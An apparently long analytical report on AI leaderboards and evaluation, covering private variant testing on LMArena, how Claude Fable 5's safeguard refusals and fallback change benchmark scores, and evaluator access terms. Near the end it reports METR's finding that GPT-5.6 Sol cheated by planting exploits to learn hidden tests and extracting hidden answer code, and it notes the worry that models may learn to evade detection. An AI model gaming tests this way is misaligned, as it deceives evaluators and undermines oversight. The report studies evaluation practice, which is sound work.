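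Later that month, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argued in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that the problem went well beyond one model. They combined data on about two million battles, Arena's term for head-to-head votes, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. To look for private tests, they also collected about 5,800 battles from January to March 2025. They found 27 private variants from Meta and ten from Google. Meta had another 16 on the vision leaderboard, for a total of 43. The startup Reka had one private variant, and academic labs had none. The paper's conference version adds that the developer with 27 variants made one model public, and it ranked second.

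Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they disclosed this. Cohere submitted four private variants during the period as an experiment to see what a lab could gain from private testing. Two were identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, which scored 1052 and 1069 on Arena, with four models in between. Two different variants of the larger Aya-Vision-32B scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

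Singh and colleagues also simulated the advantage of testing several variants and publishing the best. They reported a gain of about 100 points for ten variants in a summary box but about 50 points for 20 variants in the main text. More variants should produce a larger gain, so the two figures can't both describe the same simulation.

### How much the best of several variants gains

Suppose that a developer tests n equally good variants, each with true score μ, and that chance variation in the votes adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation s. The variants' measured scores will differ even though the models are equally good, and the developer publishes the highest. Its expected value is:

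E[best score] = μ + c(n) × s

Here c(n) is the average value of the largest of n independent draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 0.56 for two variants, 1.54 for ten, 2.00 for 27 and 2.25 for 50. With ten equally good variants, the published score is expected to be about 1.54 s above the true value. Most of this gap comes from the first few variants, and going from ten to 50 widens it by less than half.

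Whether the gain from testing several variants is large enough to matter depends on s. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. Dividing 11 by 2.25 gives an s of about 4.9, so ten variants would gain 7.5 points and Meta's 27 would gain about 10. The identical Aya models had wider margins of error, roughly 21 points either way. If those are 95% intervals, s was nearer 11, and ten variants would gain about 17 points.

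A gain of 100 points from ten variants would need an s of 65, far more than voting noise can explain, so the simulated variants must also have differed in their true scores. That fits *The Leaderboard Illusion*, which describes them as a family with an average score of 1200. Developers also normally test variants that differ.

If the variants' true scores vary with standard deviation τ, the best measured score is expected to exceed the average by c(n) × √(τ² + s²), and noise accounts for s² / (τ² + s²) of that gap. If τ is 20 points and s is 10, for example, the best of ten variants would score about 34 points above the average. About 7 of those points would come from luck, and the other 27 or so would come from a real difference in how much Arena's voters liked the model.

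*Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note supporting LMArena's reply, makes the same distinction. It treats the real part of the gain as harmless, since helping a developer find its best model is part of what a benchmark is for, and points out that the lucky part shrinks as new votes arrive. If Arena pools 3,000 new votes with 3,000 old ones, the lucky part does fall, but only by about half.

But a variant that Arena's voters prefer may not be better at anything else, and Maverick's experimental version was customised for those voters. A competitor that submits only one variant also misses the real part of the gain from testing several. So LMArena has the stronger argument about noise, but its critics are right that testing many variants can still make a leaderboard misleading.

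### The rest of the reply, and what changed

LMArena disputed several other claims, arguing for instance that the different scores for identical models were statistical noise because their margins of error overlapped. The margins did overlap, and a 17-point difference is unremarkable with margins that wide. But a developer exploits the same kind of noise when it publishes only its best result, so LMArena's argument doesn't really answer the criticism.

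LMArena denied favouring big labs or having an unstated policy. It wrote that any provider could submit as many variants as capacity allowed, and that its rules on unreleased models had been public since March 2024. It said it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models since January 2025, including vision models, two to three times as many as for xAI or OpenAI. It did not dispute that Meta had tested 27. It promised to state explicitly that every provider may test multiple variants, which suggests the earlier rules had not been clear enough.

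The two sides also disagreed about how much open models benefit from Arena. LMArena objected to a figure of 8.8% for open-source models and gave 40.9% for open models as a whole. Most of the gap comes from different definitions. Singh and colleagues credited fully open-source models with 8.9% of the data and open-weight models with 29.7%, for a total of 38.6%. They attributed 20.4% to OpenAI and 19.2% to Google. LMArena replied that it shows the best models more often to improve the experience for users, and the biggest labs often have several of them.

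The data matters because developers can train on it. In one experiment, Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, and the model's win rate on a test called ArenaHard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena objected that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 prompts judged by an AI rather than by human votes. Singh and colleagues cited a 98.6% correlation between ArenaHard and Arena itself. This correlation is a good reason to expect some benefit on Arena, but it doesn't show that the gain would be nearly as large.

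LMArena did change some of its rules. It had first proposed to mark a score as provisional only if a developer tested more than ten models in parallel, and only until 2,000 fresh votes came in. In September 2025 it introduced a "preliminary" tag for any model tested anonymously before release, which stays until "enough" fresh votes come in. The new rule covers more models, but its vote threshold is vaguer.

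The 2026 rules on early releases also address the Maverick problem, through the written confirmation and the threat of removal. Arena can enforce them more easily when a model's weights are downloadable, because outsiders can compare the released model with the tested version. For a hosted model, Arena has to rely much more on what the developer tells it.

The two strongest recommendations in *The Leaderboard Illusion* were to publish every private result permanently and to cap the number of private variants, for example at three per provider at a time. Arena adopted neither recommendation. Developers can still withdraw an anonymous model, and the only limit on variants in the 2026 rules is Arena's capacity.

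### Fable 5 while nobody could use it

Neither of the two conventions was really designed for a case like Claude Fable 5. Anthropic launched the model on June 9 and disabled it within days, after a US government directive that Willison (2026) quoted on June 13. Arena listed the model on five leaderboards on June 10 and added it to a sixth, for web search, on June 15, while it was still unavailable.

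This is hard to reconcile with the rule that a launched model's API must stay accessible for 30 days. Arena's changelog lists no removal of Fable 5 in June, though Arena keeps its main record of retired models elsewhere. The rule was probably meant for developers who withdraw a model by choice, and Arena may have expected Fable 5 to return soon.

Anthropic announced on June 30 that it would begin restoring access to Fable 5 the next day (Willison, 2026). On July 12, Arena recalculated the model's scores on four leaderboards, including search, using only votes from July 1 onward, so that those scores described the model people could use again. Arena did not recalculate the model's score on its main text leaderboard.

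Artificial Analysis had fewer rules to interpret, because its Intelligence Index combines results from benchmarks it runs itself. Artificial Analysis (2026) tested Fable 5 before release with Anthropic's cooperation and placed it first on launch day, with a score of 64.9. A week later, Artificial Analysis (2026) moved to a new version of the index with harder tests. Fable 5 was still first, with a score of 60 that included some answers from its fallback model, Claude Opus 4.8. The drop of almost five points reflects the new tests and is not evidence that the model changed.

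Artificial Analysis noted that Fable 5 was "currently unavailable" and named Opus 4.8, with 56 points, as the most intelligent model that people could use. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had 55. Anthropic's lead over OpenAI was five points with Fable 5 and one point without it.

### What buyers and people tracking progress need

A buyer in mid-June needed the second figure. Opus 4.8 was only one point ahead of GPT-5.5 and cost $1.78 per task against $0.99, so GPT-5.5 was arguably the better purchase for many jobs. Fable 5's score could matter to a company planning a contract for later in the year, but nobody knew when access would return. Arena's convention of listing available models is right for most buyers, provided that Arena also removes models that become unavailable.

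Someone tracking progress needs the strongest result, even if the public cannot use the model that produced it. A list of public models shows an advance only when a company chooses to release it. Arena first listed a Mythos-class model on June 10, 64 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and 106 days after Anthropic's staff began using an early version. Removing every model the public could not use would also have made the frontier appear to move backwards in June, although no model had become less capable.

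Listing the best model measured doesn't fully solve this, because outside testers can only measure models that developers let them use. They had no access to Mythos 5, so an index based on their results would also have left it out.

A tracker can serve both kinds of reader by listing restricted models separately, or by recording who could use each model on the date of its test. Buyers could then ignore the entries they can't act on, and the tracker could keep a model's history after access ends. The main risk is that readers might mistake a company's own figures for independent results, because a separate list would contain many scores from developers' launch tables. The tracker would need to label those scores clearly.

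## Scoring a model whose safeguards refuse or divert questions

A tracker can correctly label Claude Fable 5 as a public model and still credit it with answers that Claude Opus 4.8 wrote. Testers differed in how they scored questions that Fable 5's safeguards blocked. On one science benchmark, Fable 5 ranked second or 94th depending on the scoring method.

### What happens to a flagged prompt

Separate AI systems called classifiers check each prompt sent to Fable 5 for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, distillation, or the development of frontier models (the most advanced ones). If no classifier flags the prompt, Fable 5 answers it and the safeguards don't affect the score.

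At launch, when safeguards flagged a question, the web, desktop and mobile apps switched to Opus 4.8 and told the user which model had replied. Claude Code also switched, but noted it only in its log. Anthropic's API returned a refusal by default, with a category such as "cyber" or "bio".

A classifier could also stop Fable 5 after it had started to answer. The June 2026 version of Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a guide for API customers, advised discarding any partial text. The API returned the refusal as a technically successful response, with a field that gave the reason for stopping. If the block came before any output, the response was empty. A harness that didn't check the field would mark the empty answer wrong, so a tester could unintentionally count refusals as failures. Inspect, the evaluation software of the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), lets a tester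 name a fallback model or record each refusal with its category.

With fallback on, the API response identified the model that had answered, marked the point where one model took over from another, and listed every attempt. But after one fallback, the API could send later turns in the conversation straight to the substitute model, Opus 4.8, for about an hour. Those turns had no handover marker because Fable 5 never received them. On a long task, a tester who counted only the markers would underestimate how much of the work Opus 4.8 had done.

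Turning on fallback didn't guarantee an answer to every question either. If Opus 4.8 was overloaded, the API returned the original refusal. Fable 5 could also decline a request itself. Anthropic distinguishes this from a classifier block, and only a classifier block triggered the fallback, although both produce the same stop reason.

### Three ways to score the same answers

Suppose that the safeguards divert a share f of a test's questions. The tested model answers the remaining questions with accuracy p, and the fallback model answers the diverted ones with accuracy q. A tester can then report any of these scores:

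untouched score = p

strict score = (1 − f)p

blended score = (1 − f)p + fq

The untouched score leaves out the diverted questions, the strict score counts each one as a failure, and the blended score credits the tested model with the fallback model's answers. Suppose 20% of questions are diverted, the tested model gets 90% of the remaining questions right, and the fallback gets 70% of the diverted ones right. The untouched score is then 90%, the strict score is 72% and the blended score is 86%.

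The untouched score looks like the natural measure of the model's own ability, but it is biased because the classifiers select questions by subject. Let d be the accuracy the model would have had on the diverted questions without its safeguards. Its score on the whole test would then have been (1 − f)p + fd, and the untouched score differs from that by:

bias = f(p − d)

The score on the untouched questions overstates the model's ability if the diverted questions are harder than the rest, and understates it if they are easier. Outsiders can't normally measure d, because that requires access to the version without safeguards.

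LatchBio, a biology software company, found this selection in the successor model, Fable 5.1. The model refused every long-horizon task in LatchBio's benchmarks and nearly every task in the biosecurity and therapeutics benchmarks. It also tended to refuse tasks about pathogens. An average over the tasks it answered would therefore describe shorter work on safer subjects, and a reader could easily mistake it for a score in biology as a whole.

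The strict score is useful even to someone who finds it unfair, because it limits what the model's score without safeguards could be. Since d must lie between zero and 100%, that score is at least the strict score and at most the strict score plus f. This range is narrow enough to be informative when f is 5%, but too wide to be of much use when f is 40%.

### What the testers found

Artificial Analysis gave Fable 5 a score of 64.9 on launch day, but that score included answers from Opus 4.8, the fallback model, on about 8% of tasks, mostly science questions. Fallback at that rate has little effect on the score. If Opus 4.8 was ten points worse than Fable 5 on those tasks, the safeguards lowered the overall score by only 0.8 points.

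Strict scoring, which counts every diverted task as a failure, would have made a much bigger difference. If Opus 4.8 solved 60% of the diverted tasks, strict scoring would have lowered Fable 5's score by about 4.8 points, nearly its whole lead of about five points over OpenAI's GPT-5.5. This estimate is rough because the index combines ten tests, so a given share of tasks doesn't correspond exactly to the same share of the score. But it suggests that Anthropic's clear lead on launch day depended on how the tester treated refusals.

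Fable 5's lead over Opus 4.8 was safer on Humanity's Last Exam. It scored 53%, more than seven points ahead, with 9% of questions diverted to Opus 4.8. If Opus 4.8 got 45% of those questions right, Fable 5's strict score, which counts diverted questions as wrong, would have been about 49%, still ahead.

Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* (2026) also reports blended results. Vals AI, which tests models on professional and academic tasks, turned on fallback after the API refused many questions, especially in biology and cybersecurity. Its results are the most informative of the group because it also published strict scores. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, Fable 5's overall score on the Vals Index fell only from 75.14% to 74.92% under strict scoring. On GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, its score fell from 93.18% to 55.56%, which moved it from second place to 94th.

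The two GPQA scores are enough to work out roughly how many questions Fable 5 refused, provided that they differ only in the treatment of refusals. The blended score exceeds the strict score by fq, the share of all questions that Opus 4.8 rescued:

fq = 93.18% − 55.56% = 37.62%

Even if Opus 4.8 answered every diverted question correctly, f, the share of questions Fable 5 refused, must be at least 37.6%. Fable 5 answered 55.56% of all the questions correctly by itself, so f can be at most 44.44%. If the two models were equally accurate on the questions they answered, f was 40.4%.

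Fable 5 ranked 94th on GPQA because it declined about four questions in ten, not because it had become worse at science. The same calculation puts its accuracy on the questions it did answer between 89% and 100%. For a chemist using the API without fallback, though, its score of 55.56% described the service fairly realistically.

Terminal-Bench 2.1 gives a better estimate of how much fallback lowered Fable 5's score, because Anthropic also tested Mythos 5 on it. Digital Applied (2026) reported from the system card that 20.9% of Fable 5's trials hit a safety refusal and switched to Opus 4.8 partway through. Over all trials, Fable 5 scored 3.7 points below Mythos 5. If Fable 5 and Mythos 5 did equally well on the trials without a switch, the whole gap came from the other 20.9%, where the switch lowered the success rate by about 18 points (3.7 divided by 0.209). Opus 4.8 may have had trouble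 taking over work that Fable 5 had begun, so those 18 points don't necessarily measure the difference in ability between those two models.

Strict scoring would have reversed the ranking of Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. It would have counted 20.9% of Fable 5's trials as failures, limiting its score to at most 79.1%, below GPT-5.5's 83.4%.

### The numbers from Agents' Last Exam

*Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives AI agents long professional tasks and checks the finished work, mostly with ordinary code. It reports that Fable 5 in Claude Code passed 22.0% of the 152 public tasks, compared with 24.0% for GPT-5.5 in Codex and 15.8% for Opus 4.8 in Claude Code.

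*Claude's Benchmark Problems* gives more detail on Fable 5, which passed 22.8% of the tasks it completed alone and 17.6% of those where Opus 4.8 did some or all of the work. The safeguards affected about 35% of tasks. These figures are inconsistent with a combined pass rate of 22.0%. With 35% of tasks diverted, the combined rate should be 21.0%, and a rate of 22.0% would require a diverted share of only about 15%.

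Sun and colleagues don't report the breakdown by fallback that would settle this, but converting the percentages into task counts suggests an explanation. A rate of 22.8% fits 23 passes out of 101 tasks, and 17.6% fits nine out of 51. The two groups add up to exactly 152 tasks, and 51 is 34% of that total, close to the reported 35%.

The combined result would then be 32 passes, or 21.1%. The published 22.0% can't come from a single run of 152 tasks, since 33 passes would give 21.7% and 34 would give 22.4%. Sun and colleagues repeated some runs, including some of Fable 5's, so the 22.0% is probably an average that includes the repeats, while the breakdown comes from one run. If so, the reported 35% is about right, and the 15% comes from mixing two sets of results.

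The differences in these counts were also small. GPT-5.5 passed 23.8% of the tasks that Fable 5 completed alone, which fits 24 out of 101, so it beat Fable 5 by one task. Under strict scoring, Fable 5 would have 23 passes out of 152, or 15.1%, slightly below its fallback model's 15.8%.

GPT-5.5's results also help check the untouched score for bias. GPT-5.5 did about as well on the tasks that Fable 5 completed alone (23.8%) as on the whole set (24.0%), so the diverted tasks were probably about as hard as the others, at least for GPT-5.5. Fable 5's 22.8% may therefore be a reasonable estimate of its score without safeguards. Testers can run this check on any benchmark by scoring another, unfiltered model on the same two groups of questions.

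### ProgramBench, where Fable 5 answered nothing

ProgramBench tests whether a model can reconstruct a program's source code from the compiled file that a computer runs. Security researchers do similar work, and Fable 5's classifiers treated the tasks as cybersecurity work. Machine Heart's *How Fable 5 Refused All 200 Questions Yet Still Ranked First* reports that the model refused every task, scored zero and still topped the leaderboard.

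The refusals are credible, since a chart in *Claude's Benchmark Problems* also shows a 100% fallback rate for ProgramBench. Fable 5's top rank on ProgramBench is more doubtful. Vals AI listed five coding benchmarks on which Fable 5 came first and described them as every coding benchmark with a scored Fable 5 result, but the list did not include ProgramBench. A model that scores zero also can't rank first if any other model has solved a task.

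If Fable 5 did appear at the top, it must have been through fallback. With f at 100%, the blended score equals q, so the entry would have shown Opus 4.8's ability under Fable 5's name. The strict score would be zero, and there would be no untouched score.

The table compares these results. The ranges are bounds calculated from the formulas above, and the strict score for Agents' Last Exam relies on the reconstructed task counts.

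| Test | Share refused or diverted | Blended score | Strict score | Untouched score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 9% | 53% | 44–53% | 48–58% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 20.9% | 84.3% | 63.4–79.1% | 80–100% |
| Agents' Last Exam | about 34% | 22.0% | about 15.1% | 22.8% |
| GPQA Diamond | 37.6–44.4% | 93.18% | 55.56% | 89–100% |
| ProgramBench | 100% | Opus 4.8's score | 0% | none |

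### The unannounced safeguard

All of these calculations assume that a tester can find out which questions the safeguards affected. For the first two days after launch, testers could not do this for every subject. In the original system card, Anthropic described a safeguard against frontier LLM (large language model) development that would not be visible to the user. The launch announcement covered only the visible safeguards.

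*Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026), an essay published the day after the release, reproduces the passage in which Anthropic describes these safeguards. Fable 5 would still answer requests about matters such as training infrastructure or AI chip design, but Anthropic would limit how effective the answers were. The possible methods were changing the user's prompt, using steering vectors (which push a model's internal activity in a chosen direction), and fine-tuning a small part of the model. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

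The essay objected that a researcher could not know whether a poor answer was the best Fable 5 could do. Testers could therefore observe neither f nor q. They would score a weakened answer as an ordinary one, which would lower p. At 0.03% of traffic, the effect on a general benchmark would be negligible. But on a test of AI research skills, the safeguard might affect a large share of the tasks, and the tester could easily conclude that the model was bad at the subject. To detect the safeguard, testers would have needed an unaltered copy of the model for comparison.

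There was a reasonable argument for secrecy. People who try to defeat safeguards often send many versions of a prompt and keep the ones that get through. They can learn which attempts failed from visible refusals, but they learn much less from slightly worse answers. But the essay also asked why, if secrecy worked better, Anthropic had not used it for biology and cybersecurity, where misuse seems more dangerous. Secrecy also prevents users from reporting mistaken flags, since they never see them.

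Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, written on launch day, asked why Anthropic didn't use a classifier to downgrade AI research requests, as it did for other subjects. Anthropic made that change on June 11. It revised the system card to describe a visible fallback to an Opus model, and the API documentation listed "frontier_llm" as a refusal category.

The visible version still diverted some legitimate work. A commenter on the essay reported being switched to Opus 4.8 while checking the mathematics in a machine-learning preprint, and said the answers were good enough that only the notice revealed the switch. Even an attentive user may not be able to tell from the quality of the answers that the model has changed, so a tester who wants to measure f needs the logs.

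### Scores that change while the model doesn't

When Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 in July, it added a new cybersecurity classifier that flagged more harmless coding requests. Mercor had tested the model in June on APEX-SWE, a software engineering benchmark, and reported the result in *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* (2026). Mercor's *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed* reports that the score then fell by about ten points, to 54.8%. Fable 5 stayed in first place, but its lead over Opus 4.8 shrank to 9.5 points.

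Almost all of the loss was in one category, which tests debugging using the records that running software produces. Fable 5's score there fell from 69.67% to 50.33%, while its score on integration tasks fell by only two points. On APEX-Agents, Mercor's test of professional work such as law and consulting, the model solved 246 of 480 tasks before the change and 243 after it, a difference well within the margin of error. If the model had become weaker in general, its scores would probably have fallen more evenly, so Mercor's explanation that the new classifier was the main cause is convincing.

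The fallback model can change too. In June, API customers had to name the substitute. The later version of Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* describes a default setting that picks one based on the category of the refusal. Some categories have no recommended substitute, so a run with default fallback can still include unanswered questions. Anthropic doesn't publish the default routing for each model, and testers have to read the responses to find out which model answered.

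Artificial Analysis (2026) used this default setting for Fable 5.1 in September. Flagged requests went to either Opus 4.8 or the newer Opus 5, and these fallback models produced about 4% of the output tokens. That figure can't be directly compared with June's 8%, which was a share of tasks. A short science question uses far fewer tokens than a long coding task, so 4% of the tokens could correspond to a larger share of the questions. Fable 5.1's index score of 66 should be compared with the 62 that Fable 5 scored on the September version of the index, not with Fable 5's original 64.9.

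A stronger fallback raises the blended score even if the tested model doesn't improve. If f is 8% and the fallback scores ten points higher on the diverted questions, the blended score rises by 0.8 points. Opus 5 was a substantial upgrade as a fallback. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that Opus 5 scored 61 on the Intelligence Index, one point more than Fable 5 with fallback. Opus 5 also has classifiers and fallbacks, although not for biology and chemistry, so comparing it with Fable 5 now depends on the safeguards of both models.

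Fallback still complicated comparisons after Anthropic had Opus 5 answer most of Fable 5.2's flagged biology questions. For example, GPT-6.2 Astra beat Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points on Agents' Last Exam, but Fable 5.2's score left out nine tasks that triggered fallback. If the test still had about 150 public tasks and Fable 5.2 passed at least as large a share as Fable 5 had, counting all nine as passes would have raised its pass rate by less than five points. Leaving them out therefore probably didn't change which model came first.

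### What the model can do or what users receive

*Claude's Benchmark Problems* argues that evaluators should report both a model's peak score and the performance developers can count on in practice. The argument is strong when the reader is a customer. People who debug software for a living got worse service from Fable 5 in July than in June, but a test of the unfiltered model would have shown no change. Publishing scores with safeguards on also puts some pressure on the model's developer to fix filters that block harmless work.

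Users don't all get the same response to a flagged question. A blended score fits an app user whose flagged questions go to Opus 4.8. A strict score fits an API customer who hasn't turned on fallback. Anthropic now also lets app users switch fallback off, so that a flag pauses the conversation, and a strict score fits them too. Users' questions also differ from those in a benchmark. Anthropic's early data showed no fallback in more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions, whereas about 40% of the GPQA questions led to a refusal. The strict GPQA score would badly mislead most customers about the service they could expect, but not those who work in chemistry.

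Other readers need to know what the model can do without its filters. Vetted organisations can use Mythos 5, so its abilities in biology and cybersecurity have practical consequences even if the public never gets access to them. Safeguards can also fail. In the system card, Anthropic judged that a well-resourced state making a determined attempt could have a significant chance of reaching Mythos 5's unfiltered biological capabilities, for instance by stealing the weights. A risk assessment based on Fable 5's refusals would leave out that danger.

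Strict scoring can also mislead in comparisons between labs, because a lab with looser filters will outscore a more cautious competitor with an equally good model. The score is a fair measure of which product answers more requests, but not of which lab has the better model. Anthropic reported whichever version suited the purpose of each test, using Mythos 5 for underlying capability and Fable 5 for the public's experience. This is sensible as long as each score is labeled with the version tested, which the first version of the system card didn't always do.

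Testers can serve both groups by publishing the diverted share together with the blended and strict scores. Readers could then work out how each model did on the questions it answered:

p = strict score / (1 − f)

q = (blended score − strict score) / f

In June, Artificial Analysis published the diverted share but only one of the two scores, the blended one, and Vals AI published both scores for GPQA but not the diverted share, for which readers can only calculate a range. ARC Prize, which objected to Anthropic's data retention terms, ran no verified test.

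## The terms on which outside evaluators get access

ARC Prize had early access to Claude Fable 5, meaning it could use the model before, or without, general availability, but it ran none of its private questions because Anthropic would have stored them for 30 days. Few testers refuse a developer's terms like this. The developer usually decides who tests a model, for how long, on which checkpoint and with how much background information, and the contract may also let the developer withhold the results.

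### Who gets chosen

Developers mostly pick their own testers, and the testers are not always independent. Microsoft's AI Red Team had more than 70 experts test GPT-5 before its release, but miclchen points out in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* that Microsoft is OpenAI's largest investor.

Commercial partners publish findings too. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* quotes Palo Alto Networks, a security company and Glasswing partner, as having "early, unbounded access" to models including Mythos, OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber and Claude Opus 4.7. The company reported that three weeks of analysis with such models matched a year of manual penetration testing, in which people try to break into a system to find its weaknesses. That result may be useful to other security teams, but it doesn't help compare the labs because it groups their models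 together.

Evaluators also choose which models to test. ARC Prize's *Official Testing Policy* limits its verified leaderboard to public models from trusted companies and requires a commercial API to bring in more than $10 million a month. ARC Prize reasons that a company with that many customers is under pressure to build a model that works in general, not just on the test. It also caps the cost of each run on its semi-private questions at $10,000 and reports the result of a single run rather than an average.

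METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, has more work than its staff can handle. On May 8, 2026, it added an estimate for Claude Mythos Preview, which ordinary customers couldn't use, to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The list still showed GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which customers could use, as models without an estimate. METR warns readers not to treat the list as a complete record of the most capable models.

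### Time and version

METR's main measure is the 50% time horizon, which is how long a human expert would take to do tasks at which METR expects a model to succeed half the time. The horizon measures how hard the tasks are, not how fast the model works, so a model with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task much faster than a person would.

Anthropic let METR test an early version of Mythos Preview during a limited window in March 2026. The Decoder reports that METR estimated the model's time horizon at at least 16 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. The interval is wide largely because only five of METR's 228 tasks take a human 16 hours or longer. At METR's usual six attempts per task, those five tasks provide only 30 attempts for distinguishing a 16-hour time horizon from a 50-hour one. More days with the model would have done little to narrow the interval.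 METR needs longer tasks and is developing them. In the meantime, it marks every measurement above 16 hours as unreliable.

METR published the estimate 31 days after Anthropic announced the model, so readers in April could not compare it with the launch table. The estimate and the table also describe different checkpoints. Anthropic's system card normally reports results for the final snapshot, whereas METR labels its entry "early". Later checkpoints often do better, so METR's 16-hour estimate may be too low for the model that Glasswing partners received.

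A time-horizon evaluation takes METR at least one to two weeks. Its staff first set up access and learn how the new model behaves, then test harnesses on a small set of practice tasks. The main test involves about 1,000 runs, which in theory take a day, but in practice the infrastructure breaks, some tasks need repairs, and several people have to check the runs in which the model may have cheated. An evaluator can do some of that checking after its access ends, but it can't repeat a broken run then.

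Many of the windows that developers and testers have disclosed are no longer than this. The table's figures come from miclchen, who compiled them with Claude Opus 4.6, spot-checked them, and asks readers to consult the original documents.

| Model and release date | Outside tester | Disclosed testing time |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | About a week |
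| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | 15 days (OpenAI) or three weeks (METR) |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | Three weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | UK AISI | Under a week |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | Two weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days |
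| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

The two figures for o3 agree if OpenAI counted working days. METR had a week or less for three of the six releases listed for it, which is at or below the bottom of its own range. The list leaves out every model whose testers disclosed no dates, so it may not be typical of the industry.

An access window can also be longer than the time testers spend on a model. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had a week with Claude Opus 4.5, which included at least two or three days of red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave). Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, received one checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 on January 24, 2026 and another on January 26. Anthropic released the model on February 5. Apollo expected the experiments it needed to take a long time to develop, and it declined to give a formal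 assessment. That was better than a hurried verdict, but it left readers with no result from Apollo.

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which AI companies can sign, describes a longer period, at least 20 business days, as appropriate for most evaluation methods. No test in the table clearly reached that. METR's test of GPT-5 came closest. METR received its first checkpoint on July 10, exactly 20 business days before the release on August 7, but its work took three weeks, and it is unclear whether its access lasted until launch day.

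*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) notes, however, that a model may change a good deal during those 20 days, so the tester may end up describing a version that the developer never releases. A tester who waits for the final checkpoint avoids this but may have only days left. The obvious compromise is to start early and repeat the most important tests on the final version, which requires the developer to extend access after it has what it needs for its own launch.

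A model can also change after its release. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) notes that the company keeps changing its models, and that its comparison scores for older models come from recent snapshots and may differ slightly from previously published scores. An evaluator who tested GPT-5.5 in April would need continued access to the same snapshot to check whether a later difference in scores came from the model or the test.

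### METR's three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR had a better version to work with when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI gave METR the final checkpoint, a "railfree" version (presumably one without some of the safeguards), and Sol's raw chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes before it answers (METR, 2026). OpenAI also supplied a guide to setting up its Codex harness, updated its answers to an earlier METR questionnaire, and described incidents involving the model. METR published its findings on June 26, when only about 20 partners could use Sol.

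Even with all this, METR did not get a number it trusted. It found that Sol cheated at a higher rate than any public model METR had tested on its ReAct harness, a simple setup in which a model alternates between reasoning and acting. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, Sol put exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

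METR scored the results in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Testers had a similar choice with Fable 5's refusals, but the estimates here differ much more, with the highest about 24 times the lowest. Leaving out the cheating attempts removes all the data for several long tasks that would have been informative, and the top of the resulting interval is more than five years of full-time work. Counting them as failures makes more sense to anyone who wants working software, since a model that steals the answer hasn't done the job. But it may understate Sol's ability, because a cheating attempt shows little about whether the model could have solved the task in the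 permitted way.

METR's figures are no basis for ranking the two labs. Sol's 11.3 hours is below the 16 for Anthropic's Mythos Preview, but each figure falls well inside the other's interval, and METR gave the 16 only as a minimum. METR does not consider any of its three figures a robust measurement. It also believes that the prompts in its harness and the exact wording of tasks can affect how often a model cheats, so clearer instructions might raise Sol's standard score with no change to the model.

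METR still had to reach a conclusion about risk, and it judged that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research work. It cited the long-term trend and other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. The judgment is reasonable and cautious about what the evidence can support, but it relies partly on the developer's own results, so it doesn't independently confirm them.

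### How much testers can see

Charnock and colleagues proposed a common vocabulary for these arrangements in January 2026. They distinguish between access to the model, information about it, and time. A tester with black-box access can send prompts and read the outputs. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the internals, such as the probability the model assigns to each possible next token, or permission to train the model further on the tester's own data. White-box access covers everything, including activations (the model's internal signals while it runs) and gradients (the signals used to adjust it in training).

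They combine these into three access levels:

| Level | Model access | Information | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box | Minimal | A minor update or a low-risk model |
| AL2 | Grey-box | Substantial | A significant jump in capability |
| AL3 | White-box | Comprehensive | A step change in capability, or a release that depends on the results |

Under this scheme, METR had only black-box access to Sol itself, a category that includes access to raw chains of thought and to versions without refusals or safety filters. METR probably received more than the minimum information, since OpenAI described actual incidents to it. METR was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had detected and reported Sol's bad behaviour. But if a later model misbehaves less, METR thinks only someone with deep access to the developer's internal systems could establish whether the model has improved or has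 learned to avoid detection.

Black-box access is often enough for comparing scores between labs. Grey-box access can help because token probabilities let a tester estimate performance with less random variation than repeated sampling does, but basic facts about the test usually matter more. In Charnock and colleagues' scheme, even minimal disclosure includes the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) and the tools the model can use, while only substantial disclosure includes the sampling settings. A tester who lacks this information may blame the model for results caused by a poor setup.

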